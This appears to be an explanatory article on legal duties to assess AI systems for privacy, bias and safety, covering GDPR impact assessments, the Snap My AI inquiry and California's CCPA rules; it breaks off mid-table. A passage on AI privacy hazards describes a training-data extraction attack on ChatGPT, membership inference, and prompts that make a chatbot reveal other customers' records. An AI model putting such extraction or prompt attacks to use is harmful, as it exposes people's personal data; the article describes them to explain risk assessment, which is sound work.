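# Risk assessment duties for AI systems: what the law makes developers assess for privacy, bias and safety

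## What a risk assessment duty is

A risk assessment duty is a legal obligation to identify the harms an AI system could cause, judge how serious they are, usually reduce them, and record the result. Legislators have put such duties into data protection law, employment rules, product regulation and laws on the most capable AI models. The EU, California, New York City, Canada, China and South Korea each have at least one. The required work varies a lot. An employer in New York City needs an audit that compares how a hiring tool treats men and women, while the developer of a very large model in California has to consider whether the model could contribute to mass casualties. But these laws use much the same basic vocabulary, most of which comes from engineering.

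### Hazard, harm and risk

The usual definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the two main international standards bodies for people who draft product standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The EU's 2024 AI Act defines risk in almost the same words, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows.

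Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applications, trained on an employer's past hires, most of whom were men. The lopsided training data is the hazard, and the harm is that a qualified woman loses an interview she should have had. If the software wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 qualified women, the risk is that one-in-ten chance together with how seriously losing the interview affects a woman. If the company rebalances the data and the figure drops to 3 in 100, that remaining chance is the residual risk.

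The error rate is only part of the probability of harm. ISO/IEC also include how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they can avoid or limit the harm. So the risk falls if recruiters reread the rejected applications, even if the software does not improve.

The engineering vocabulary does not fit AI perfectly. The ISO/IEC guide defines harm as injury to health or damage to property or the environment, which would exclude a lost interview. The AI Act keeps the formula but covers more kinds of harm. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) describes the act as product regulation enhanced to cover fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Risks to rights are harder to calculate because there is no agreed scale for the severity of an unfair rejection, whereas an engineer can often estimate how frequently a brake fails and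 what the crash does to a driver.

### Developers and deployers

A developer builds a system, or has someone else build it, and supplies it under its own name. EU law calls this party the provider, whether or not it charges money. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work. The company selling the hiring software is a developer, and the employer who buys it is a deployer. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own loan officers is both.

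The developer of a hiring tool knows what the training data contained and can change it, while the deployer knows who applies for the jobs and whether recruiters read past the top ten names. An assessment by either one alone will have gaps. Legislators have divided the duties differently. New York City's rule falls on the employer, while the heaviest duties in the EU AI Act fall on the developer.

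### The seven parts of a duty

Whatever the law, a duty of this kind has to settle seven matters.

| Part | What it settles | For the hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When the duty begins | An employer plans to rank applicants by software |
| List of risks | Which harms count | Unequal treatment of women; a leak of applicants' data |
| Method | How to find the harms and estimate them | Run the software on old applications and compare the results |
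| Test of what is acceptable | When the assessor may stop | The gap between men and women stays below a set size |
| Record | What goes on paper | A dated report of the data, the results and the fixes |
| Check | Who examines the work | An auditor, a regulator or the public |
| Sanction | What a breach costs | A fine, or an order to stop using the software |

A system's use, the type of data involved or the size of the model can trigger the duty. Hiring and credit are among the uses that trigger the AI Act's full duties, while American state laws on the largest models apply based on the number of computing operations used in training.

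*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) divides risk assessment into identification, which means finding the sources of harm, and analysis, which means estimating how likely and how severe the harm is. A hazard missed during identification is never analysed, so it matters which risks the assessor looks for. Researchers disagree about what those should be. One classification collected in the overview sorts AI risks into seven domains, such as misinformation and privacy. Another, which covers only society-wide risks from general-purpose models, has thirteen categories, including warfare and harm to animals and other non-humans. A law can narrow the search by naming the risks, but one that refers broadly to fundamental rights leaves much of the choice to the assessor.

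In the product-safety tradition, the manufacturer identifies the likely users, then the intended use and any misuse predictable from ordinary human behaviour, then each hazard over the product's life, from installation to disposal. It estimates the risk from each hazard. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer reduces it and repeats the process. ISO/IEC also put the safeguards in a fixed order: safer design first, protective devices second, and information for users last, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. For the hiring software, this would mean better training data first, then human review of rejections. A line in the manual telling recruiters not to rely on the score would come last and could not replace either measure.

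The test of what is acceptable is probably the hardest part to write. The ISO/IEC guide describes tolerable risk as the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society", and gives no figure. The AI Act also leaves much to the developer. As the Carnegie Endowment (2024) explains, a developer's own risk management helps it determine what counts as "effective" human oversight of its product, or "appropriate" statistical properties in its data. Technical standards are supposed to turn those terms into concrete steps. Until they do, two honest developers could disagree about whether the same 3-in-100 error rate is acceptable.

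### Self-assessment, audit and approval

Most duties begin with the organisation assessing its own system, which makes sense because developers know their models best. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some developers also claim to be better at drawing out a model's full abilities in a test. The same paper points out that a company has a conflict of interest when it designs tests that could show its product to be dangerous. Companies' internal audit teams do catch problems, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that outsiders and the general public do not regard them as credible or independent.

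*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) defines an audit as a structured check of past or present behaviour against standards or rules set in advance. In an external audit, the checker comes from outside the organisation. An external audit therefore needs both set standards and an independent auditor, and both are scarce. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on AI audits, found more than 28 auditing approaches aimed at 33 different qualities. Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor, and over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role. In aviation, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete a set course of training. About two thirds of the AI audits in the review were concepts or proposals, so the figures reflect an immature field of research more than the practice of working auditors. External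 audits of the companies building the most capable models are still largely at the proposal stage, as in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

Approval is also different, because the product cannot go on sale without it. The US Food and Drug Administration treats some AI medical software as a medical device, which requires risk analysis before sale and surveillance afterwards. The EU's conformity assessment also comes before sale. Depending on the product, the developer or a "notified body" (a testing organisation designated by national authorities) usually carries it out, rather than a regulator.

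These arrangements are easy to confuse. A company that says an "independent assessment" cleared its system may mean that a consultant read its self-assessment, not that a regulator with the power to block a release approved it.

### Privacy, bias and safety

The harms in these laws fall mostly under privacy, bias and safety, and evidence about one says little about the others.

For privacy, the assessor asks what personal information goes into the system, where it comes from, who can see it, how long the organisation keeps it, and whether it could come out again in the system's answers. Much of this is descriptive work, and the assessor can do a lot of it before the system runs.

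An assessor has to count outcomes to find bias, because a data map doesn't show it. If 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 women get an interview, the gap appears only when the assessor knows which applicants were women and compares the rates. This can conflict with privacy, since testing for racial bias requires data about race, which privacy law tightly restricts. In 2026 the EU added a provision on bias detection, Article 4a, to the AI Act. It is one of only two exceptions to the act's rule that it leaves data protection law untouched, according to Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the act as it stood on 27 July 2026.

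Safety evidence comes from trying to make things go wrong. For a medical system, that may mean feeding it unusual scans and counting the errors. For a general-purpose model, testers do what the field calls red teaming: they play the part of an attacker and try to get the model to misbehave. They also test for dangerous capabilities, for instance whether the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The measure here is uplift, or how much more a person can do with the model than without it. The methods are still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) was a draft out for public comment in late November. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, and SI is short for super intelligence, the term in its recent titles.)

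### Where the method came from

Risk assessment duties are older than AI law. The oldest model is the environmental impact statement, which the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 introduced. Before a large construction project begins, someone has to describe its good and bad effects on wildlife, air, water, cultural sites and the local economy, and other agencies and the public can read the result. *FactSheets* (2018) notes that the act inspired similar laws in other places and fields, and that the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed an algorithmic version. In 2018 Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, published another, which *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) lists among the early examples.

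Public comment was a large part of the appeal. According to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), it opened up agencies that were used to deciding in private, although officials still tended to judge effects piecemeal. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) argues from the same history that who has to answer to whom matters more than what the form contains. It gives the example of environmental racism, where American agencies had a long record of siting harmful projects in poor and already polluted neighbourhoods. Public anger and a series of lawsuits changed the assessments, leading to an executive order that directed agencies to take environmental justice into account.

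People also disagree about what an assessment should oblige an organisation to do. Under a purely procedural duty, an organisation may go ahead despite the harm, as long as it has assessed it carefully. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for a substantive commitment to accountability and non-discrimination, an idea it borrows partly from California's environmental law.

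Privacy impact assessments brought the method to computer systems. The US Congress required them of federal agencies in 2002, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) later required a version from companies and public bodies for risky uses of personal data. *Technocracy, pseudoscience and performative compliance* (2023) criticises NIST's method for assessing privacy risk. The phrase "performative compliance" also aptly describes a persistent worry about every duty of this type, that organisations will fill in the form and change nothing.

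The practice of repeatedly assessing and reducing risk comes from product safety. So does the EU's CE mark, which manufacturers put on products such as toys and kettles to declare that they meet EU law. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) describes how the AI Act applies these long-established tools to AI. The product-safety model is stricter than the environmental one because it bans the sale of unsafe products. It is also less open, since the manufacturer's file normally goes to inspectors and not to the public.

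### The voluntary standards

An organisation that has to assess an AI system will usually reach for a published standard, and four come up again and again.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), is free, and the agency describes it as voluntary. It arranges risk management under four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation. "Map" means setting out a system's context and the people it affects, "measure" means estimating likelihood and impact, and "manage" means choosing safeguards and monitoring them. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for comment, called SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, with the same four functions in its emblem.

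ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on identifying, assessing and treating risks specific to AI. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) states that nobody can get a certificate for it, and its scope, in CEN/CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894* (2024), covers only guidance. Irigoyen and colleagues, however, list it as certifiable.

An outside auditor can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001. The standard sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls in the standard, under nine objectives. The standard requires a risk assessment, and also an impact assessment where a system could seriously affect people.

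ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (2025), explains how to do an impact assessment for a single AI system. Its contents list covers intended and unintended uses, the data, the model, the place of deployment, the people affected, the likely benefits and harms, and the measures to deal with them. The standard is guidance, and organisations cannot be certified against it.

Laws and official policies do rely on these documents. A 2024 White House memorandum, since replaced, had federal agencies align their assessments with the NIST framework. But following a standard is not the same as obeying a law. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, says that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the AI Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. For a firm selling hiring software, a lawsuit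 is a risk under either approach, but an unfair rejection that no applicant discovers may hardly count as a risk to the firm, even though it is the kind of harm the act addresses. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats this as a conceptual conflict that adding an annex to the standards could not resolve, though it finds ISO/IEC 42005 closer to the European approach than ISO/IEC 42001.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation's processes. It does not show that any particular product meets the law, so a certified company can still sell software that rejects qualified women.

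In the EU, only a harmonised standard gives those who follow it a legal presumption that they comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A standard gains that status when the EU cites it in its Official Journal. Europe's standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 23894 as a European standard in February 2024, but adoption alone does not create that presumption. The same bodies have been drafting a separate standard on AI risk management for the act, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

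## Privacy assessments under the EU's GDPR

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, does not mention AI, but it governs almost any handling of personal data, meaning information about someone who can be identified. It therefore applies to any AI system that is trained on such data or processes it in use. Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it starts handling personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

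### When an organisation needs a DPIA

Article 35 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) specifically mentions new technologies but sets no numerical threshold. It lists three cases that always require a data protection impact assessment (DPIA): extensive automated profiling that leads to serious decisions about people, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. Each national regulator also publishes a list of other activities that require one.

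For everything else, the EU's data protection regulators agreed on nine criteria in 2017.

| Criterion | Example with an AI system |
|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring | Ranking job applicants |
| Automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Refusing a loan with no human involved |
| Systematic monitoring | Recognising faces on street cameras |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Answering questions about an illness |
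| Large scale | Training on millions of messages |
| Matching or combining datasets | Joining purchase records to social media posts |
| Vulnerable people | A tutoring app for children |
| New technology, or a new use of it | A generative model that talks to customers |
| Processing that can keep people from a right or a service | Screening customers before a bank offers them an account |

As a rule of thumb, an organisation needs a DPIA if its data processing meets two of the criteria, though sometimes one is enough. An organisation that meets two and decides against a DPIA should record its reasons. Most AI products that handle personal data meet at least two. The hiring software from the previous section, for example, would meet at least the criteria for scoring and new technology.

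### What the assessment contains

Article 35(7) of the GDPR says a data protection impact assessment must contain at least four things. The UK kept the same list after leaving the EU, in the part of its own GDPR headed *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*.

The assessment must systematically describe what the organisation plans to do with the data and why. It must also assess necessity and proportionality, which means asking whether the organisation needs this data for its purpose and whether a less intrusive way would do. Finally, it must assess the risks to the people concerned and set out measures to deal with them. The organisation must take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and where appropriate seek the views of the people affected. It must review the assessment when the risk changes.

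A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) must cover more than privacy risks. Article 35 refers to people's "rights and freedoms", which regulators take to include freedom of speech and freedom from discrimination. A DPIA on a hiring tool should therefore consider unfair rejections, even though the AI Act requires a separate fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from certain deployers.

If the DPIA shows a high risk, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the regulator before it starts processing the data. Regulators apply this only to the risk that remains after safeguards, so an organisation that reduces a high risk to medium can go ahead without consulting them. Read literally, the article would send nearly every DPIA to the regulator, because it refers to a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller". The regulator has eight weeks to give written advice,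 or fourteen in complex cases, and can ban the processing. Breaching Article 36 or the DPIA requirement in Article 35 can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### When one firm trains the model and another uses it

The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, must carry out the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). A processor, which handles data only on a controller's instructions, does not have to carry out its own DPIA but must help the controller with one. These roles do not correspond exactly to developer and deployer, because the same company can be a controller for one activity and a processor for another.

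A company that trains a model on personal data is normally the controller for the training. In September 2024 Ireland's regulator opened an inquiry into whether Google had been required to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before training its language model PaLM 2. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, sees the inquiry as part of a trend of regulators checking the assessment itself as well as whether the underlying data use is legal.

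A company that builds the finished model into its own service is the controller for that use. When the messaging company Snap built a chatbot on OpenAI's technology, the UK regulator treated Snap as the sole controller of its users' data and OpenAI as a processor. If OpenAI had also kept the conversations to train models for its own purposes, it would probably have become a controller for that training. A developer can share an assessment of its model with deployers, who can draw on it but must still assess their own use.

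### Privacy hazards particular to AI

An ordinary database stores a customer's address in a known field, so the company can find and delete it. Once a model has trained on the address, the company may not know whether the model retains it.

Language models learn by predicting the next word, and they can store some passages word for word, especially those repeated often in the training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They told it to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it began reproducing its training text. About $200 worth of queries produced more than 10,000 memorised passages, some of which contained people's contact details.

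Membership inference is the attempt to work out whether a particular person's data was in a model's training set. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri et al., 2017) describes an attack that exploits models' tendency to be more confident about examples they have already seen. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, knowing that someone's data was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. The attack works less well on the largest models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) reports that it mostly did little better than guessing on text from the initial training. It is more likely to work on a small dataset that the model passes over many times, which is often what a company uses to adapt a model to its own customers.

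Models can also infer sensitive traits from ordinary text. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave language models comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer personal attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Removing names from a dataset does little to prevent this. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation counts as sensitive data, so a company may be handling sensitive data it never asked for.

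Finally, a chatbot can leak data that was never in its training set. If it has access to customer records, it may show them to the wrong person, either because of a fault or because an attacker wrote prompts that made it do so. The software around the model can also fail. In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations.

### When a model counts as anonymous

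The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer has an incentive to argue that its model contains no personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's regulator took that view of large language models, reasoning that they store fragments of words and the statistical links between them rather than facts about people.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. It adopted the opinion in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract training data about individuals directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both assessments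 take account of all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The opinion does not set a numerical threshold for "insignificant", but it describes the evidence a regulator may want from a developer that claims its model is anonymous. This includes how the developer selected and cleaned the data, how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference, and the developer's DPIA or its reasons for deciding that it did not need one.

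Whether a model is anonymous also affects deployers' duties. If it is, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, but it does apply to any personal data users type in. If the model retains personal data, the EDPB expects a deployer to check, as thoroughly as the risk warrants, whether the developer trained it lawfully. A small firm that rents a model over the internet can't do much beyond reading the developer's documents.

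### A worked example: the support chatbot

Suppose an online furniture shop wants a chatbot to answer customers. It plans to fine-tune a general-purpose model (train it further for a narrower task) on 400,000 old support messages, and the model's developer will host the result. The plan involves a large amount of data, a new technology, and health data, since some customers mentioned an illness when explaining a late payment. Because it meets these three criteria, the shop needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

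The assessment starts by tracing the data. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a customer-service agent usually receives a question, searches a knowledge base, retrieves the customer's order history, writes a reply and sometimes processes a refund. The shop has to describe how data moves through these steps while the agent is in use, and how old messages went from the archive into training. For each step, it records what data moves, who can see it and how long it is kept.

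The shop then asks whether it needs the old messages. It could instead write a few hundred sample answers and let the chatbot look up the product pages. Suppose this version resolves 55 of every 100 queries in a trial, while the version trained on real messages resolves 70. The shop now has an argument for using the messages, but not for leaving the customers' names in them.

| Step | Hazard | Safeguard | Residual risk |
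|---|---|---|---|
| Old messages go into training | The chatbot repeats someone's address or illness | Remove names, addresses, duplicates and messages about health | Medium |
| The public uses the trained model | Someone works out that a person once complained to the shop | Fewer passes over the data; an attack test before launch | Low |
| A customer asks about an order | The chatbot shows another customer's order | The order database checks the login and returns only that customer's records | Low |
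| A customer mentions debts or an illness | Staff or the developer read it or reuse it | Delete logs after 30 days; a contract bars the developer from training on them | Medium |

The order-history safeguard is better than telling the chatbot to keep orders private, because the model never receives other customers' records. For the training data, the shop can measure the remaining risk by planting 1,000 invented customer records in the training messages and having testers try to extract them. Even if the testers recover none, up to about 3 in 1,000 records might be recoverable, under a common statistical rule that sets the upper limit at about three divided by the number of trials. The table lists the risk as medium rather than low because of this limit and because a more skilled attacker could recover more than the testers.

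With no high risk left, the shop can launch without consulting the regulator. But if the chatbot could change the delivery address for anyone who typed in a name and an order number, the shop would have to add a proper identity check or consult the regulator under Article 36.

### Snap's "My AI"

The best-documented dispute over a chatbot's DPIA took place in the UK. Snap launched My AI for Snapchat's paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all UK users on 19 April. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined Snap's assessments under Articles 35 and 36 of the UK GDPR. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes in unusual detail documents that normally stay private.

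Snap completed its first DPIA three days before the launch and had produced four versions by late May. In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found all four inadequate, with gaps in each of the four elements a DPIA must contain. The assessments did not clearly explain how Snap used conversations for advertising or how long it kept each type of data. They did not address how talking to a generative chatbot differs from typing into a search engine, a difference that could affect how much people reveal. The risk ratings were single words, given without reasons.

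The gaps concerning teenagers were especially serious. In the weeks when only subscribers had My AI, about 35% of its daily UK users were aged 13 to 17. Snap wrote that the risks were "compounded" for this group, yet the first two versions of its assessment contained no extra safeguards for them. Some of the listed safeguards were also out of date. Three versions relied on a pop-up notice warning users not to share sensitive information, but Snap later removed that warning from the notice without recording why.

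The ICO threatened to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had done a proper assessment. Snap submitted a fifth DPIA on 22 November 2023. This one described, step by step, how data moved through Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements. Snap identified seven main risks. For each, it rated the likelihood and severity, listed its safeguards, gave the residual risk and explained why it had rejected other measures. For example, Snap thought it "probable" that teenagers would not understand what happened to their data, and rated the overall risk high before safeguards and low after them.

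In May 2024 the ICO accepted the fifth version of Snap's assessment and closed the case without a fine or an order. It also dropped the charge under Article 36, which requires a company to consult the regulator before launch if the residual risk is high. In all four earlier versions, Snap had rated the residual risk for teenagers as high and marked it "accepted", but had not consulted the ICO. Snap replied that the rating was a clerical error and that it had meant medium, which a senior executive confirmed in a signed witness statement. The ICO accepted the explanation but noted that it seemed inconsistent with a process Snap had called rigorous.

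The ICO checked whether Snap had assessed the risks, not whether it had judged them correctly. It expressly declined to endorse Snap's view that people would, if anything, be more cautious with My AI than with a search engine. It also did not comment on an oddity in the fifth DPIA, where Snap described two risks as both "probable" and "significant" but rated one high overall and the other medium. Stephen Almond, the official who signed the decision, described the case as "a warning shot for industry" (ICO, 2024).

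### Unpublished paperwork?

The GDPR does not require organisations to publish their data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). Regulators encourage them to release at least a summary, but most people affected by a system will never see the assessment, and neither will researchers. An organisation could write a poor DPIA, or write it after making the important decisions, and nobody outside would know. California goes a little further by requiring businesses to report regularly to its privacy agency on the assessments they have done.

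Regulators can demand to see a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). When the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) first asked informally for the DPIA on Snap's chatbot, Snap answered that it was "not minded to share it at this stage". The ICO issued a formal notice on 19 May 2023 and had complete copies of all four versions by 5 June. Apparently in response to the pressure, Snap rewrote its notice to users that December and later let parents switch the chatbot off. Courts can examine a DPIA too. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London found a police force's DPIA for facial recognition deficient, in a case that a member of the public had brought.

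But the ICO got its copies three months after the launch, and My AI stayed available throughout. The power to demand a DPIA helps only when a regulator has a reason to use it, which is more likely with a well-known app with many teenage users than with a furniture shop's chatbot.

Nobody has good figures on how most DPIAs turn out. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya et al., 2024), a systematic review of research on how privacy assessments work in practice, found 45 studies. Only four were quantitative, and many of the interview and case studies had weak methods. The review concluded that evidence of effectiveness was still lacking, so it remains unproven whether DPIAs protect people or are empty paperwork. Companies probably do better assessments when they expect a regulator to check them.

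Businesses have a different complaint, that they do too much paperwork. La villa numeris' *GDPR* (2026), a position paper from a French think tank, describes a tendency to carry out DPIAs where the law does not require them. Differences between the national lists add to the uncertainty for a company that operates in several countries.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the national lists of what does and does not need a data protection impact assessment with EU-wide lists, and introducing a common template and method. The proposal is part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) would draft the lists, template and method, and the Commission would adopt them. According to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor welcomed the harmonisation but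 wanted the EDPB, rather than the Commission, to have the final say.

The package also contained a narrower definition of personal data. This change could matter more for AI than any template, because an organisation that holds no personal data does not have to carry out a DPIA. The member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position keeps the existing definition, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

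Talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has a position too. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described Parliament's political camps as still far apart. On 7 December, the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its negotiations because of divisions within its largest group, the European People's Party. For now, Article 35 and the national lists apply unchanged.

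## California's privacy risk assessments

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives California residents rights over the personal information that businesses hold about them. In 2020 voters approved a ballot measure that strengthened the act, created the California Privacy Protection Agency and required it to write rules on risk assessments. Those rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025). They resemble the GDPR's duty to carry out a DPIA.

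The act covers for-profit businesses operating in California that meet at least one of three tests. They have annual revenue above $26.625 million, they buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households, or they earn half or more of their revenue from selling or sharing it. Many automated systems may escape the rules simply because the firm using them is outside the act, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out. A "consumer" is any California resident, so employees and job applicants count. (California regulates the most capable AI models separately, under a law called SB 53.)

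### What triggers an assessment

Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026) counts six kinds of high-risk processing that require an assessment.

| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Selling personal information, or sharing it for targeted advertising | A budgeting app passes users' financial details to an advertising network |
| Processing sensitive personal information | An app stores its users' diagnoses |
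| Using ADMT for a significant decision | Software decides whom to hire from recorded interviews |
| Inferring traits by systematically observing workers, students or applicants | Warehouse software rates employees' reliability from their movements |
| Inferring traits from someone's presence in a sensitive location | A data firm guesses at illnesses from visits to clinics |
| Training certain systems on personal information | A shop trains face recognition on customers' photos |

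Automated decision-making technology (ADMT) here covers only software that makes a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the software's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who clicks "approve" on every recommendation doesn't meet that standard.

A significant decision is one about financial or lending services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Advertising does not count.

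The training trigger applies if a business intends to use personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions, or to train technology that recognises faces or emotions, verifies identity or profiles people's bodies. It also applies if the business intends to let someone else use the system for one of these purposes. Training a general chatbot on customers' messages does not alone require an assessment. The furniture shop in the previous section, which needed a DPIA in Europe, might not need an assessment in California unless it also processed sensitive information, such as customers' health details.

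### What the business must consider and write down

The business must first describe its purpose for processing personal information in more specific terms than "to improve our services". It then identifies the categories of personal information involved, including sensitive ones, and the minimum it needs. It also sets out how it will collect and use the information, how long it will keep it, roughly how many people the processing affects, what it will tell them and who else will receive the data. For ADMT, it must explain the system's logic and how it will use the output. Finally, it identifies the benefits, harms and safeguards, and decides whether to go ahead.

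Businesses must put most of this in a written risk assessment report, but they can leave out the benefits and harms. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that businesses must still identify both, but that the agency dropped the requirement to document them "to simplify implementation for businesses at this time". The omission is strange because the assessment's stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing when the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits. A business can therefore produce a complete report without showing how it weighed the two.

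The rules give no formula for weighing benefits against privacy risks. Benefits to the business, consumers, other stakeholders and the public all count, so a company can weigh its own savings against its customers' loss of privacy.

BCLP's *Risk Assessments Under the CCPA* lists discrimination among the regulations' examples of harm, alongside unauthorised access to data, loss of control over personal information, coercion, and economic, physical, reputational or psychological harm. However, a business does not have to test whether its software discriminates. The November 2024 draft would have required businesses to evaluate automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for discrimination, but under the final rules, policies and training against discrimination are safeguards a business may consider.

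Employees whose jobs involve the processing must take part in the assessment. Consulting outside experts or the people affected is optional. The report must list the people who supplied information for the assessment and those who reviewed and approved it, except for lawyers who gave legal advice. Nobody has to sign the report, but at least one approver must have the authority to take part in deciding whether the processing goes ahead.

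### Deadlines and filings

| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Assess new processing | Before it starts |
| Assess processing that began before 2026 and continues | 31 December 2027 |
| Review an assessment | At least every three years |
| Update it after a material change | As soon as feasible, and within 45 calendar days |
| File information on assessments from 2026 and 2027 | 1 April 2028 |
| File information on later assessments | 1 April of the following year |
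| Hand over a full report on request | Within 30 calendar days |
| Keep the assessment | As long as the processing continues or five years after completion, whichever is later |

In its regular filing, the business gives its name and a contact, the period covered, the number of assessments it conducted or updated, in total and by trigger, and which of the act's categories of personal information they involved. It does not have to include the assessments themselves. A member of its executive management team must attest that the business did the assessments and certify, under penalty of perjury, that the submitted information is true. That person must be directly responsible for compliance with the assessment rules and know enough to answer accurately, but does not have to certify having read every assessment.

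The agency will use the filings to publish a summary and to decide where businesses need more guidance. The filings will contain little about any particular system. To learn more about one, the agency or the state's attorney general has to request the full report. Littler, an employment law firm, notes that either can do so at any time.

A business may reuse an assessment it prepared under another law if it adds anything California requires that the original lacks. The law firm Littler says a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under the EU's GDPR would cover much of the same information. A DPIA has to set out the risks, so a company that serves both markets may end up with a fuller record than California requires.

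### A worked example: screening tenants

Suppose a company that manages 30,000 apartments wants software to accept or reject rental applications with no human involved. It plans to train a model on the payment records of 60,000 past tenants. Accepting or rejecting a rental application is a significant decision, so both the training and the later use of the model require an assessment. The company must assess the training before it starts, when there is no model to test, and the use before the model screens its first applicant.

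The company writes that its purpose is to predict which applicants will fall two months behind on rent in their first year. It decides it needs payment dates, rent amounts and ZIP codes, but not tenants' messages to the repairs desk. The expected benefits are faster answers for applicants and less unpaid rent. The possible harms include a leak of payment records and unfair rejections.

Before launch, the company tests the model on past tenants who always paid on time. The model would have rejected 6 of every 100 who paid the full rent themselves, but 15 of every 100 who used a housing voucher. California bars landlords from turning people away because they use vouchers. The company suspects that ZIP codes are a proxy for voucher use, so it removes them and retrains the model. The rejection rate for voucher users drops to 7 in 100.

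The regulations did not require that test, and the company can leave the 15-in-100 result out of its report. It has to record the safeguard, but not the harm or how well the safeguard reduced it. An investigator reading the report would see that the company had dropped ZIP codes but might not be told why.

If the model goes live in 2027, the company's filing due by April 2028 will count one more assessment for training and one more for significant decisions. From 1 January 2027, the company must also tell applicants about the software in advance, explain its decisions on request, and let them opt out or appeal to a human reviewer.

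Unless another trigger applied, the company could avoid both assessments by having an employee make the final decision, provided the employee understood the score, read the rest of the application and could overrule the model. The software would then no longer be ADMT. That might be good for applicants if the employee really reviewed the applications. But the company would judge for itself whether that was happening, and it would have nothing to file.

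### How the rules got narrower

The agency circulated its first draft in September 2023 and revised it in December 2023 and March 2024. It began the formal process in November 2024. After the first round of comments, it made large cuts, which it published in May 2025. Its board adopted the result by 5 votes to 0 that July.

| | November 2024 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| ADMT | Also covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision | Only software that decides without human involvement |
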